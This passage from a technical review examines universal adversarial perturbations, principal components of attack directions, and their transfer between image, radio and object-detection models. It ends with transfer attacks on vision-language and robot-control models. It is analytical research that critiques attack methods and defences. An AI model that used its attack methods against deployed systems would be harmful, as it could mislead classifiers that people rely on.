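Dohmatob and colleagues also prove that principal components can meet the overlap condition. If the first k eigenvalues of the gradient directions add up to s, the overlap is at least α on all but a fraction (1 − s)/(1 − α²) of the inputs. This is the formula of Kamath and colleagues with s in place of λ. A hundred components that together account for 90% of the eigenvalue sum give the same guarantee as one component with λ = 0.9, so a subspace can succeed where its first component alone would fail. The theorem also holds for centred components, but their eigenvalues are smaller, so the guarantee is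 weaker. Dohmatob and colleagues centre the gradients in their experiments.

A random subspace of k dimensions has an overlap of about √(k/d), so it can also meet the condition, and choosing one requires no surrogate. For a linear classifier with normally distributed inputs, Dohmatob and colleagues calculate that a random subspace of √d dimensions and a perturbation of length √(d/k) are enough to fool the classifier on 68% of positive inputs. For inputs with 150,528 coordinates, this means 388 dimensions and a modest perturbation of length 20, about 5% of a typical input's length. An attacker who knew the boundary's normal from white-box information could achieve the same with a perturbation of length 1.

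The 2022 version of the paper goes further and shows that if the positive region is bounded and the inputs are spread uniformly over it, a randomly chosen vector √d times shorter than a typical input fools the classifier on nearly all of them. This is because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface, where a small random step is likely to lead outside.

Photographs don't satisfy this assumption. The images in the 2016 work on universal perturbations had an average norm of about 50,000, so the random vector would have a norm of about 130, or a third of one brightness level per coordinate. Rounding pixel values to whole numbers causes errors of roughly that size and doesn't change most labels.

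The results for smooth classifiers are more plausible, but their proofs don't cover fully trained networks. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that the conditions hold for networks with random weights in all but the last layer, and for two-layer networks whose weights barely move during training. They also tested a fully trained network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from eights, and perturbations fooled it at rates above the predicted minimum. For that prediction they set θ to zero, which assumes that the gradient is constant near an input. Extending the results to more than two classes is still an open problem.

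### When the boundary curves around the inputs

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues analyse flat and curved boundaries separately. In their flat model, the boundary normals near almost all inputs lie in or close to an m-dimensional subspace, and each input is at distance 1 from the boundary. They show that a random direction from the subspace fools the classifier, on average, on a large share of inputs, so at least one direction must do so. The required perturbation length grows with √m.

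For a linear classifier with 1,000 classes, a perturbation of length 261 is enough to fool 80% of inputs. The same formula would give about 3,200, or 12 times that length, if the normals to the decision boundaries could point anywhere in 150,528 dimensions. Even at length 261, the perturbation is hundreds of times longer than the shortest one for each input. The formula gives an even greater length for deep networks, because their normals typically span more dimensions than there are classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore conclude that flat boundaries can't fully explain why deep networks are so vulnerable to universal perturbations.

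Curvature changes this result substantially. Suppose an input lies inside a circular region of radius 5, at a distance of 1 from the edge. A step at right angles to the shortest route reaches the edge after a distance of 3. If the edge were a straight line, the same step would run parallel to it and never reach it. A step in the opposite direction reaches the circular edge after the same distance, so the sign no longer matters.

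The curvature theorem assumes that the boundary bends around nearly every input, by at least κ, along most directions in one m-dimensional subspace. A single vector of length about

1/√κ + c/(κ√m)

then fools nearly all inputs, where c depends only on the share of failures allowed. For κ = 0.2, m = 100 and 10% failures, the length is 3.5 times the distance to the boundary. Some further failures come from directions in the subspace that lack the required curvature.

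A larger subspace now makes the bound smaller, whereas in the flat model it makes the bound larger, because a random direction from a larger subspace makes less progress towards each boundary. In the curved model, moving sideways is enough. The main risk is a step that leads straight away from the boundary, and this becomes less likely as m grows.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this on LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10. They averaged the boundary's curvature matrices near 100 training images and kept the leading eigenvectors. Random vectors from the subspace they span fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images, at a fifth of the norm random noise would need. Their 2016 algorithm achieved a similar rate but needed at least 2,000 training images.

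This result supports PCA-based attacks only indirectly. The theorem's subspace comes from second derivatives, which measure how the boundary bends, while PCA on gradients or DeepFool perturbations finds the main directions of the boundary's normals. In the same test, random vectors from the leading components of the normals had a lower fooling rate than random vectors from the curvature subspace. The two subspaces may overlap, but the theorem doesn't require them to, because it assumes nothing about the normals.

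Dohmatob and colleagues object that the curvature assumption is difficult to check, because it refers to the closest boundary point for every input, which is hard to find in practice. Curvature is also not a weakness in itself. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that how easily an attacker can fool a classifier on an input depends on how far the input is from the boundary, not on the boundary's shape. In neural networks, though, the curved directions and the vulnerable directions happen to be correlated.

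### From the surrogate to another model

The lower bound of Dohmatob and colleagues applies to any subspace, including one computed from a different model. To use it for a transfer attack, an attacker would need to know that the surrogate's components overlap substantially with the target's gradients. None of the theorems above establishes this, because each concerns a single classifier.

Two models can classify the same data accurately without sharing any adversarial directions. For example, suppose the training data consists of (1, 1) with a positive label and (−1, −1) with a negative one. One linear classifier uses only the sign of the first coordinate, and another uses only the sign of the second. Both classify the two points correctly, but their normals are perpendicular. PCA on the first classifier's perturbations returns (1, 0) with a top eigenvalue of 1, and no step along (1, 0) changes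 the second classifier's output.

The diagonal (1, 1) is a shared direction here. Moving either point √2 along the diagonal takes it to both boundaries, and any further movement changes its label in both classifiers. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018) proves that a shared direction exists for linear classifiers in general. Given any separable training set, the normal of the maximum-margin classifier (the one whose boundary stays as far as possible from the nearest points) works against every linear classifier that labels the set correctly. This normal is a weighted sum of training points, with positive weights for one class and negative weights for the other, so it has a positive inner product with the normal of any classifier that separates the two classes.

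They extend the result to linear classifiers trained on independent samples and to some two-layer ReLU networks, but the direction that works for the linear classifiers may not work for the ReLU networks. The proofs also don't show that an attacker who inspects one surrogate will find a shared direction. As in the two-point example, PCA on a linear surrogate returns that surrogate's normal, which may differ from the maximum-margin normal.

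Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, prove a stronger result about training. Their data fall into k clusters whose centres are nearly perpendicular and have length √d. They consider two-layer ReLU networks of any width trained by gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps. If training reaches a low enough loss, the same direction fools every such network on nearly all new inputs. This direction is the sum of the positive clusters' centres minus the sum of the negative clusters' centres. The attacker subtracts a perturbation in this direction from positive inputs and adds it to negative ones. If each label accounts for a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation of length on the order of √(d/k) is enough. Frei and colleagues also construct a network that classifies the same data correctly and withstands every perturbation of length up to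 √d/8, so the vulnerability is not an inevitable result of the data.

In this setting, different models provably share a weakness, but an attacker doesn't need a surrogate to exploit it, because the direction depends only on the cluster centres and their labels, which the attacker could estimate from labelled data. No comparable theorem covers deep networks trained on photographs. Liu and colleagues only hypothesise that different models have similar subspaces. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues claim that networks share curved directions, but their evidence is measured angles between subspaces, not a proof.

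## Measurements of shared directions inside one model

The theorems don't determine how closely a trained network's perturbations align, or how often moving an input along their shared directions changes the network's label, so both have to be measured. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made the first such measurements in 2016 on CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier.

### The normals to CaffeNet's decision boundary

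For each image in a validation set, one experiment computed the shortest perturbation that changes CaffeNet's label and scaled it to length one, which gives a unit normal to the decision boundary. It then computed the singular values of a matrix of these normals and of a matrix of random unit vectors. The singular values fell faster for the normals, so the normals are concentrated in far fewer directions than the random vectors.

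They then drew a random vector from the span of the first 100 singular vectors, scaled it to an l2 norm of 2,000 and added it to images they had not used for the decomposition. This vector fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of the images. A random vector of the same norm from the whole input space fooled it on 10%, and an optimised universal perturbation fooled it on 85%.

The optimised perturbation came from an algorithm that processes images one at a time. If the current perturbation doesn't change the network's label for an image, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that does, then shrinks the total back to the size limit. It repeats this over the images until the perturbation changes the network's label on enough of them.

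### The gap between 38% and 85%

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say the gap arises because the algorithm looks for the direction with the highest fooling rate, while a random draw does not. A rough calculation supports this explanation. They estimate that random noise needs a norm of about 20,000 to fool CaffeNet on most images, and that this is √d times the distance to the boundary, where d is the number of input coordinates. For 150,528 coordinates, the distance is about 52. A random vector of norm 2,000 typically extends about 200 along any given direction in a 100-dimensional subspace if it is drawn from that subspace, but only about 5 if it is drawn from the whole space.

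If every image had a single flat boundary at distance 52, with a normal inside the subspace, the random vector would move about 40% of images across their boundaries and another 40% just as far away from theirs. The match with the measured 38% is partly luck, because distances vary, the normals lie only partly in the subspace, and each image borders several classes. But with such flat boundaries, random vectors could never move more than 50% of images across on average, however well the subspace captured the normals.

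A fixed vector that fools the network on 85% of images has to push most of them across some decision boundary when added with the same sign, which is possible with 1,000 classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that another classifier, GoogLeNet, gave most perturbed images one of a few labels. They suggest that these "dominant labels" occupy large regions of the input space. A vector that points towards such a region can move images from many classes into it.

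The algorithm also uses information that PCA on the normals lacks. The normals describe the boundary about 52 away from each image, whereas the algorithm computes its later steps from images it has already moved by up to 2,000, so it can respond to more distant boundaries and to curvature. In the earlier LeNet experiment, random vectors from the most curved directions reached nearly 85%, so PCA on the normals may miss some useful directions. Running the algorithm inside the 100-dimensional subspace would have shown how much of the gap comes from missing directions, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not report doing this.

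### Many directions work

The algorithm's result depends on the order in which it visits the images. On GoogLeNet, five different orders gave five universal perturbations that looked similar, but no two had a normalised inner product above 0.1, so they were at least 84 degrees apart. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) attributes this diversity to the subspace of curved directions. If most vectors in a subspace are universal perturbations, many of those perturbations are nearly perpendicular to each other.

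Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to defend a network called VGG-F by retraining it on images carrying perturbations from a pool of ten. A newly computed universal perturbation still fooled the network on 76% of images, down from 94% before retraining. After a second round with a new pool, the rate was 80%. The vulnerability therefore does not depend on any single direction, and a network that has learned to resist a few directions remains vulnerable to others.

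Fewer than 100 components can be enough. In *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), random vectors from the span of the first five singular vectors had an average fooling rate of 36% under an l-infinity limit. The rate was only 1.7% on adversarially trained models, and the paper cites this as evidence that such models have no shared directions. However, adversarial training also moves decision boundaries further from the inputs, so a fixed-size perturbation would fool fewer images even if the boundaries' normals agreed perfectly. Comparing the singular values would be a better test.

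Researchers still cite the CaffeNet result. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists a shared subspace of normals among the explanations for adversarial vulnerability.

### One component from 64 images

Kamath and colleagues looked for the same pattern in other kinds of perturbation. They trained a ResNet18 classifier on CIFAR-10 and computed singular values for its gradients, FGSM perturbations and DeepFool perturbations, using 500 and then 10,000 test images. The values dropped similarly for all three kinds and both sample sizes.

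Singular values drop somewhat even for random vectors. For 10,000 random unit vectors in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the largest is about 3.5 times the smallest, so only a steeper drop is evidence of shared directions. Kamath and colleagues plot the singular values but don't state the top eigenvalue λ, which their theorem requires to be close to 1.

Their fooling rates on ImageNet are more informative. They computed the first gradient component from 64 images and compared it with the 2016 iterative algorithm, which they ran on the same images. The table gives both methods' fooling rates at three l2 norms.

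| Network | Method | Norm 18 | Norm 32 | Norm 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Gradient component | 12% | 19% | 34% |
| VGG16 | Iterative algorithm | 11% | 20% | 36% |
| VGG19 | Gradient component | 13% | 21% | 38% |
| VGG19 | Iterative algorithm | 11% | 19% | 31% |
| ResNet50 | Gradient component | 10% | 16% | 28% |
| ResNet50 | Iterative algorithm | 9% | 16% | 28% |

The two methods are about equal here only because the iterative algorithm was run on so few images. In 2016, with 10,000 images and a norm of 2,000, it fooled VGG19 on 84.5% of validation images.

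With the usual settings for these networks, the norm of 2,000 in the 2016 experiments becomes about 35 on the scale Kamath and colleagues use, close to the middle column of the table. They give the average norm of their images as 450, but 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1 can't have a norm above 388, so they must also have standardised the images by subtracting the average brightness and dividing by the standard deviation. Standardising changes the average image's norm, so their norm of 18 isn't equivalent to 2,000 in the 2016 experiments, even though each is described as 4% of the average image's norm.

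At roughly equal perturbation size, the first component fools VGG19 on 21% of images. The iterative algorithm's perturbation fools it on 19% when computed from 64 images and on 84.5% when computed from 10,000. The first component settles quickly on a direction much less effective than the best one, and components computed from 1,024 images did no better than those from 64.

### Singular vectors of hidden layers

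In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) had already described a stronger attack that used equally few images. They searched for a perturbation v that changes the output of one of the network's hidden layers as much as possible. For a small v, the change on an image is approximately Jv, where J is the Jacobian of that layer. They stacked the Jacobians for 64 images and looked for the v of a given size that makes the stacked change largest.

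If the l2 norm measures both the size of v and the change, the solution is the first right singular vector of the stacked Jacobians. If the loss is treated as the "layer", each Jacobian is a single row, the loss gradient, and the stack is the perturbation matrix with unscaled rows. PCA on gradients is therefore a special case of their problem. A hidden layer gives many thousands of rows per image instead of one, which may explain why so few images are enough.

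Khrulkov and Oseledets measured v with the l-infinity norm and the change in the layer with a norm that adds up tenth powers, so that the largest changes dominate. Ordinary SVD software can't solve this version, so they used a generalised power method. It starts from an arbitrary vector and repeatedly multiplies it by the stack and the stack's transpose, with a simple nonlinear adjustment after each multiplication. The method never needs the whole matrix, which for one layer of VGG19 and 64 images would occupy about 30 terabytes.

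When each pixel value could change by up to 10, the best perturbations fooled VGG16 on 52% of images, VGG19 on 60% and ResNet50 on 44%. A perturbation computed from only 16 images still fooled VGG19 on 56%. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that this attack is stronger than theirs, but point out that it requires searching for the best layer and norm.

Part of the hidden-layer attack's advantage comes from the larger size of its perturbation. Changing all 150,528 values by 10 gives an l2 norm of 3,880, or about 67 on Kamath and colleagues' scale. The fair comparison is therefore with the last column of the table, where the gradient component reached 34%, 38% and 28%. The hidden-layer attack still leads by 16 to 22 percentage points.

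Layers close to the input tended to give the highest fooling rates. On VGG19, a pooling layer after the second block of convolutions gave 60%, while three layers in the next block gave between 33% and 52%. A larger singular value did not always mean a higher fooling rate. The pooling layer had a singular value of 785, while one of the later layers had a singular value of 3,064 and a fooling rate of 52%.

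The perturbations looked like repeated edges. Khrulkov and Oseledets noticed that they resembled the images that most strongly activate an edge-detecting layer in GoogLeNet, and suggested that edge-like noise disrupts a basic stage of image recognition. Their method uses no labels, losses or decision boundaries, yet it finds a better direction than PCA on loss gradients. This supports the explanation that universal perturbations exploit simple visual patterns, although they still needed white-box access to find theirs. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) extends the method to perturbations that leave many pixels unchanged.

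### Singular values within a single image

Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much adversarial attacks change the singular values of each colour channel in an image, relative to the original values. They attacked 1,000 images with PGD and C&W on three ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-50, EfficientNet and a Vision Transformer). They also tested an adversarially trained ImageNet model and a ResNet-50 trained on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. About 70% of the relative changes were near zero on ImageNet and about 80% on CUB-200. They conclude that adversarial perturbations occupy a few dominant directions.

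But these singular values, like those in their truncation test described earlier, come from one image's pixel grid, not from the perturbation matrix. Savostianova and colleagues explicitly describe the same kind of measurement, in which they reshaped each PGD perturbation into an image, examined each channel separately, and averaged the results over 5,000 images. This average doesn't measure what the perturbations have in common.

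Even for a single image, small changes in the singular values don't prove that the perturbation has low rank. For example, a 2×2 image with rows (10, 0) and (0, 5) has singular values 10 and 5. Adding a perturbation with rows (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0) moves them to about 10.05 and 4.95, changes of 0.5% and 1%. But the perturbation has full rank, and both its singular values are 0.5. It mostly rotates the image's singular vectors, and comparing singular values doesn't detect that rotation.

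Savostianova and colleagues found that PGD mainly affects an image's smaller singular values. Random noise would be expected to do the same, because any small perturbation changes the large singular values by only a small percentage. Noise of the same norm would therefore be a useful baseline.

Liu and colleagues nevertheless use the histograms to explain why their attack is more successful on CUB-200 than on other datasets. They suggest that bird classifiers rely on a narrow set of features, which makes the perturbations of different images more alike. That may be true, but testing for similarity between images would require stacking the 1,000 perturbations as rows of a matrix and computing its singular values, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did for CaffeNet.

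### From one model to another

The singular values of a perturbation matrix can't show whether two models share directions, because they measure how concentrated the vectors are, not where they point. Applying the same rotation to all of one model's perturbations would leave the singular values unchanged but could move the principal components anywhere. Two networks could have identical singular values and perpendicular perturbation subspaces, since a space of 150,528 dimensions has room for 1,505 mutually perpendicular subspaces of 100 dimensions each. Finding out whether models share directions requires comparing their directions or testing one model's directions on the other.

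The 38% fooling rate has the same limitation. The held-out images test whether the directions work on new inputs, but the attacked network is the same one used to compute the normals.

The 10% baseline is weak for a different reason. Random noise consists mostly of fine-grained variation between neighbouring pixels, so the difference between 10% and 38% could come from CaffeNet's particular weaknesses, from smoothness, or from both. Testing a random mixture of 100 smooth patterns, chosen without inspecting a network, would help separate the two effects. The closest comparison in the 2016 experiments was the average of the ImageNet images, which had a much lower fooling rate than the optimised perturbation at a similar norm. But that average is a single, very smooth pattern, and other smooth patterns might have much higher fooling rates.

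## Attacks that send no queries to the target

An attacker who can't query the target must choose the whole perturbation beforehand, including its sign, and learns nothing from a failed attempt. In 2018, Sadeghi and Larsson tested a first principal component on radio signals under these conditions. Most comparable work on images used other kinds of fixed perturbation, so it gives only indirect evidence about principal components.

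### A radio receiver the attacker has not seen

The target in Sadeghi and Larsson's experiment was VT-CNN2, a convolutional network that identifies which of 11 modulation schemes a signal uses. A modulation scheme is a way of encoding data in a radio wave. Each input has 256 numbers, two for each of 128 moments, and each pair describes the wave's strength and phase at that moment. The signals came from a public dataset of 220,000, half of which were used for training. Signal power ranges from a hundredth of the noise power to about 63 times the noise power.

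The attacker transmits the perturbation at the same time as the signal, and the receiver gets the sum of the two. A perturbation at −10 decibels relative to the signal has a tenth of the signal's power, or 32% of its l2 norm. That is much larger than the 4% common in image experiments, but radio receivers already have to handle noise. If the signal is ten times as powerful as the noise, this perturbation is only as strong as the noise.

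Sadeghi and Larsson first attacked VT-CNN2 with white-box access, using the first principal component of the network's normalised loss gradients as the perturbation. At −10 decibels, it cut the network's accuracy by half. It reduced accuracy more than the 2016 iterative algorithm for universal perturbations, and far more than Gaussian noise of the same power.

PCA was also much faster. With 50 inputs, it took 0.3 seconds at every perturbation size because it needs only one gradient per input. The iterative algorithm took between 20.5 and 30.5 seconds, and was slowest for the smallest perturbations, because it keeps searching until its perturbation fools enough inputs.

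For the black-box attack, they computed the component on a fully connected substitute network with five hidden layers. They also shifted the perturbation by a random amount of time, wrapping the end around to the start, because a real attacker can't easily synchronise with the transmitter. This shifted component reduced VT-CNN2's accuracy almost as much as the unshifted white-box component. The comparison changes both the source network and the timing, so neither change seems to weaken the attack much.

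Sadeghi and Larsson tested only one dataset, one target and one substitute, and they report the black-box results only as a plot. They don't state what they trained the substitute on, but it was probably the same dataset, since the substitute's inputs and classes match VT-CNN2's. If so, the two networks may agree partly because they learned from the same signals, and an attacker who had to record different signals might do worse.

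The success of the shifted perturbations also suggests a simpler explanation for the transfer. If signals are equally likely to start at any moment and the network treats shifted copies of a signal alike, then shifting every perturbation by the same amount leaves the second-moment matrix unchanged. The principal components of such a matrix can each be taken to be a sine wave. Shifting a sine wave by half its period reverses its sign, so a component that works at every shift also works with either sign.

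In that case, the substitute is mainly useful for finding the right frequency, and a well-chosen sine wave might work almost as well. Sadeghi and Larsson compared their component only with the iterative algorithm's perturbation and with Gaussian noise, which spreads its power over all frequencies. Their results show that the component beats unstructured noise, but not that an attacker needs a substitute to find an effective perturbation.

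### The channel between attacker and receiver

Sadeghi and Larsson added the perturbation directly to the receiver's input. A real perturbation first travels through a radio channel, which changes its strength and phase by a different factor at each moment and so changes its direction as a vector. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) simulated this effect with VT-CNN2 as the target. When the perturbation was weak, a white-box attack that ignored the channel barely reduced the model's accuracy.

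An attacker who knows the channel can correct for it. Dividing each entry of the perturbation by the channel's factor restores the intended direction exactly, but uses most of the power when the channel is weak. Kim and colleagues had more success multiplying each entry by the factor's complex conjugate, which cancels the change in phase and puts the most power where the channel is strongest.

They used PCA for attackers who lack some of this information. If the attacker knows the channel but not the input signal, the rows of the perturbation matrix are perturbations for 40 signals collected earlier. If the attacker knows the input signal but only the distribution of the channel, the rows are perturbations for that signal under many simulated channels. The first attack did better, so knowing the channel helped more than knowing the signal.

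In their black-box test, the substitute had the same architecture as VT-CNN2 but was trained differently. The attack did about as well as one with access to VT-CNN2 and limited knowledge of the channel. In a longer version of the study, *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) added a substitute with one more hidden layer of 256 units. At high perturbation power, the perturbation from this substitute did only about as well as the attack that ignored the channel.

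This is hard to reconcile with Sadeghi and Larsson's result, because their substitute differed from the same target by much more than one layer. The channel may magnify small differences between networks, or overlap in training data may matter more than architecture. Each study reports only one substitute with a different architecture, so the gap between their results could also be due to chance. The radio evidence on whether principal components transfer between architectures is therefore one clear success and one near failure.

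The longer version also compared PCA with a variational autoencoder, a kind of autoencoder that can generate new examples. After training on 2,000 perturbations, the autoencoder beat PCA when the attacker knew the channel but not the input. When the attacker knew neither, the two did about equally well.

### How the receiver can defend itself

A fixed perturbation is easy to prepare, but the receiver can easily learn it. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems* (Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the transmitter sends pilot signals whose content the receiver already knows. The receiver subtracts each pilot from the signal it received, which leaves the noise plus the perturbation. Averaging over 10,000 pilots shrinks the noise by a factor of 100 and gives a close estimate of the perturbation, which the receiver can subtract from later signals.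 In the modulation test with this defence, a single fixed vector reduced accuracy only from 69% to 67%.

Bahramali and colleagues propose training a network to generate a different universal perturbation for each transmission. This attack reduced accuracy to 23%, even though the defender had trained a generator of the same design and subtracted its perturbations. At first the generator's outputs were so similar that subtracting an average of them defeated the attack, so Bahramali and colleagues added a training term that pushes the outputs apart. Without any defence, the generator was no more effective than a single vector against modulation recognition. Perturbations from a generator trained on a substitute did only slightly worse than white-box ones. This suggests that perturbations transfer between radio networks, but it isn't specific evidence that principal components do.

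If components tolerate shifts in time, the attacker can vary the perturbation more easily by shifting it randomly for each transmission. The shifted copies would largely cancel in the defender's average. But the defender could subtract the pilots, run PCA on the residual, and remove the few directions in which the residual is concentrated. If the component is close to a single-frequency wave, all its shifted copies lie in a very small subspace, which the defender could remove while losing little of the signal.

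Both versions of the subtraction defence need a cooperative transmitter. Modulation classifiers are also useful for surveillance, where the receiver listens to a signal from an unknown transmitter and has no pilots to compare it with. Defending such a receiver requires a classifier that tolerates or detects perturbations.

Kim and colleagues tried the first approach in the longer version of their study by adding ten slightly noisy copies of each signal to the training data. With small amounts of noise, this improved accuracy at every perturbation strength they tested. They also had the classifier label 20 noisy copies of each received signal and abstain if the vote was too close. In one example, 14 copies of a perturbed signal got the right label and 6 got the label the attacker wanted, so the classifier abstained.

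Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification*, tried to detect perturbed signals. They passed the output of VT-CNN2's last feature layer to a support vector machine, whose score for each class depends on how close that output is to stored training examples. If no class scores above a threshold, the system rejects the signal. They set the threshold so that the system also rejected 10% of the unperturbed signals it had classified correctly. When the perturbation was as strong as the noise, accuracy was almost 20% higher than for VT-CNN2 without the defence.

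Zhang and colleagues tested the defence only against white-box perturbations from an iterative algorithm. It might work even better against a component transferred from a substitute, because an attacker with a substitute has less information. It might also work less well, because the support vector machine's scores are nearly flat far from the training examples. That flatness could mislead an attack that follows the machine's gradients, but a component from a substitute doesn't depend on them. Zhang and colleagues first published this work in 2021 and posted it as a preprint in 2025, so it does not cover defences newer than 2021.

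### Fixed perturbations on unseen image classifiers

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the best-known transfer test for fixed image perturbations in 2016. They computed a universal perturbation on each of six ImageNet classifiers, using 10,000 images and changing no pixel value by more than 10, then added each one to the other classifiers' inputs. Each row in the table below gives one perturbation's fooling rates, rounded to whole percentages, against the networks listed in the columns.

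| Computed on | VGG16 | VGG19 | VGG-F | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 78% | 73% | 63% | 56% | 57% | 63% |
| VGG19 | 74% | 78% | 64% | 57% | 54% | 58% |
| VGG-F | 42% | 42% | 94% | 72% | 48% | 47% |
| CaffeNet | 40% | 40% | 74% | 93% | 48% | 48% |
| GoogLeNet | 39% | 40% | 46% | 44% | 79% | 46% |
| ResNet152 | 47% | 46% | 46% | 46% | 51% | 84% |

How well a perturbation transfers depends on the surrogate. VGG19's perturbation fooled every other network on more than 53% of images, while GoogLeNet's fooled them on only 39% to 46%. Perturbations also transferred better between similar networks. VGG16 and VGG19 have nearly the same design, and VGG-F and CaffeNet are both small eight-layer networks. The fooling rate averaged 73% within these two pairs and 49% for all other combinations.

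No combination fell below 39%, which could mean that all six networks share some weaknesses, or that many patterns of this size fool any of them. The test included no data-free pattern for comparison. Random noise fooled CaffeNet on 10% of images in the earlier test, but that noise had only about half the l2 norm of these perturbations, so it is not a fair baseline.

The iterative algorithm produced these perturbations, so none is a principal component. A first component would probably do worse, since even on VGG19 itself, the one Kamath and colleagues computed was far less effective than an iterative perturbation computed from 10,000 images. The table therefore shows how well a good fixed perturbation can transfer, and an attacker using PCA alone can expect less.

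### Singular vectors that change few pixels

*Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* added newer networks to the comparison in 2024. It extends the hidden-layer attack of Khrulkov and Oseledets, whose perturbations change nearly every pixel. After each round of the power method, the new version keeps only the largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so the final perturbation changes 5% of the pixels. This perturbation is a singular vector of the Jacobians in a generalised sense, not a principal component of adversarial perturbations.

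The paper computed both kinds of perturbation from 256 images on each of nine networks and tested them on the other eight. The dense perturbations transferred poorly, with fooling rates between 7% and 35% in 70 of the 72 combinations. The other two combinations had fooling rates around 90% on InceptionV3, although the dense perturbation computed on InceptionV3 itself fooled it on only 28% of images. The paper cropped perturbations or padded them with zeros to fit networks with other input sizes, which may have contributed to this discrepancy.

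The sparse perturbations did far better on some targets. They fooled a DenseNet and three ResNets on 66% to 98% of images, whichever network they came from, but fooled EfficientNet-B3 on only 9% to 15%. They fooled two transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small squares, on 17% to 58% of images, with most rates below a third.

This advantage is weak evidence about sparsity or shared directions, because the sparse perturbations were much larger. The dense attack could change each pixel value by 10 out of 255, while the sparse attack could change its chosen pixels by the full range. A sparse perturbation that does so in all three colours has an l2 norm 5.7 times that of the dense perturbation, or about 22,000 for a 224 by 224 image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that random noise with a norm of about 20,000 would fool CaffeNet on most images.

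The perturbation computed on EfficientNet-B3 fooled that model on only 15% of images but fooled ResNet101 on 77%. Its success on ResNet101 therefore can't be due to a strong weakness found in EfficientNet-B3. More likely, ResNet101 is sensitive to many scattered patterns of extreme pixels. The paper's baselines are other optimised attacks, so they don't show how well randomly placed pixels of the same magnitude would have worked.

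### Visible patches against object detectors

Some attackers don't need their perturbation to be small. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, like a printed sign, that a person could wear or carry so that an object detector fails to find them. In *Eigenpatches*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2023) trained 375 patches against YOLOv7, a widely used detector, and computed principal components of the patches' pixel values. Each patch already works on many images, so the components capture what different universal solutions have in common rather than what the perturbations of different images share.

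They rebuilt each patch from the first k components and placed it on every person in the test images. They then measured the detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as the detector finds more of the people and raises fewer false alarms. A lower score means a stronger attack.

| Patch on each person | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 0.73 |
| Plain grey | 0.74 |
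| Rebuilt from 2 components | 0.63 |
| Rebuilt from 8 components | 0.58 |
| Rebuilt from 64 components | 0.57 |
| Rebuilt from 256 components | 0.51 |
| Original trained patches | 0.46 |

Plain grey patches had no effect, so the trained patches didn't work merely by covering people up. Eight components recovered more than half of the original patches' effect. The next 56 added almost nothing, and even 256 recovered about four fifths. The patches therefore share a few useful patterns, but much of their effect depends on details that differ from patch to patch. Part of the shared effect may come from the average patch. PCA software often subtracts the average before computing components and adds it back when rebuilding patches, and Bayer and colleagues don't report a test of the average patch alone.

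These experiments used the same detector for training and testing, so they don't measure transfer. Bayer, Becker and colleagues came closer to testing transfer in *Traversing the Subspace of Adversarial Patches* (2024). On the original detector, they compared patches rebuilt from 64 principal components with patches rebuilt by two kinds of autoencoder. Precision was 0.70 with PCA and 0.72 and 0.73 with the autoencoders, so the more complicated methods brought no clear benefit.

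They then trained detectors with YOLOv7's architecture from scratch and attacked them with the original 375 patches. The patches lost most of their advantage over plain grey ones. On a detector trained on a large dataset of crowds, precision fell from 0.95 to 0.84 with the trained patches and to 0.85 with grey ones. On a detector trained on the smaller dataset used to make the patches, the grey patches did more damage, lowering precision from 0.80 to 0.61, while the trained patches lowered it to 0.71.

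Neither study tested patches built from principal components on an unseen detector. Such patches seem unlikely to work, because the components came from patches that failed to transfer even to networks with the same architecture.

The components did help with defence. Bayer and colleagues added random combinations of them to people in the training images. A detector trained with combinations of 128 components reached a precision of 0.90 when attacked with the original patches, compared with 0.85 on images without patches. The detector had apparently learned to treat a patch as a sign that a person was there. Training with a single original patch worked almost as well, at 0.89, so using a subspace added little to the defence.

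### Vision-language models

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of perturbation components on an unseen vision-language model, which processes images and text together. Recent attacks on such models use universal perturbations, singular vectors or transfer from a surrogate, but don't combine them in this way.

*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) comes closest in its aim. It uses only public image datasets and CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to generate a single perturbation that makes many other models assign images to a class the attacker chose. Its targets include image search services and vision-language models. This is strong evidence that fixed perturbations can still transfer to current systems, but this perturbation isn't built from principal components.

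*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes a universal patch for models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. While optimising the patch on a surrogate, the attacker adds an invisible perturbation to each image to counteract the patch's effect. This hardens the surrogate, so the patch has to rely on features that still work against a more robust model, which are more likely to be shared between models.

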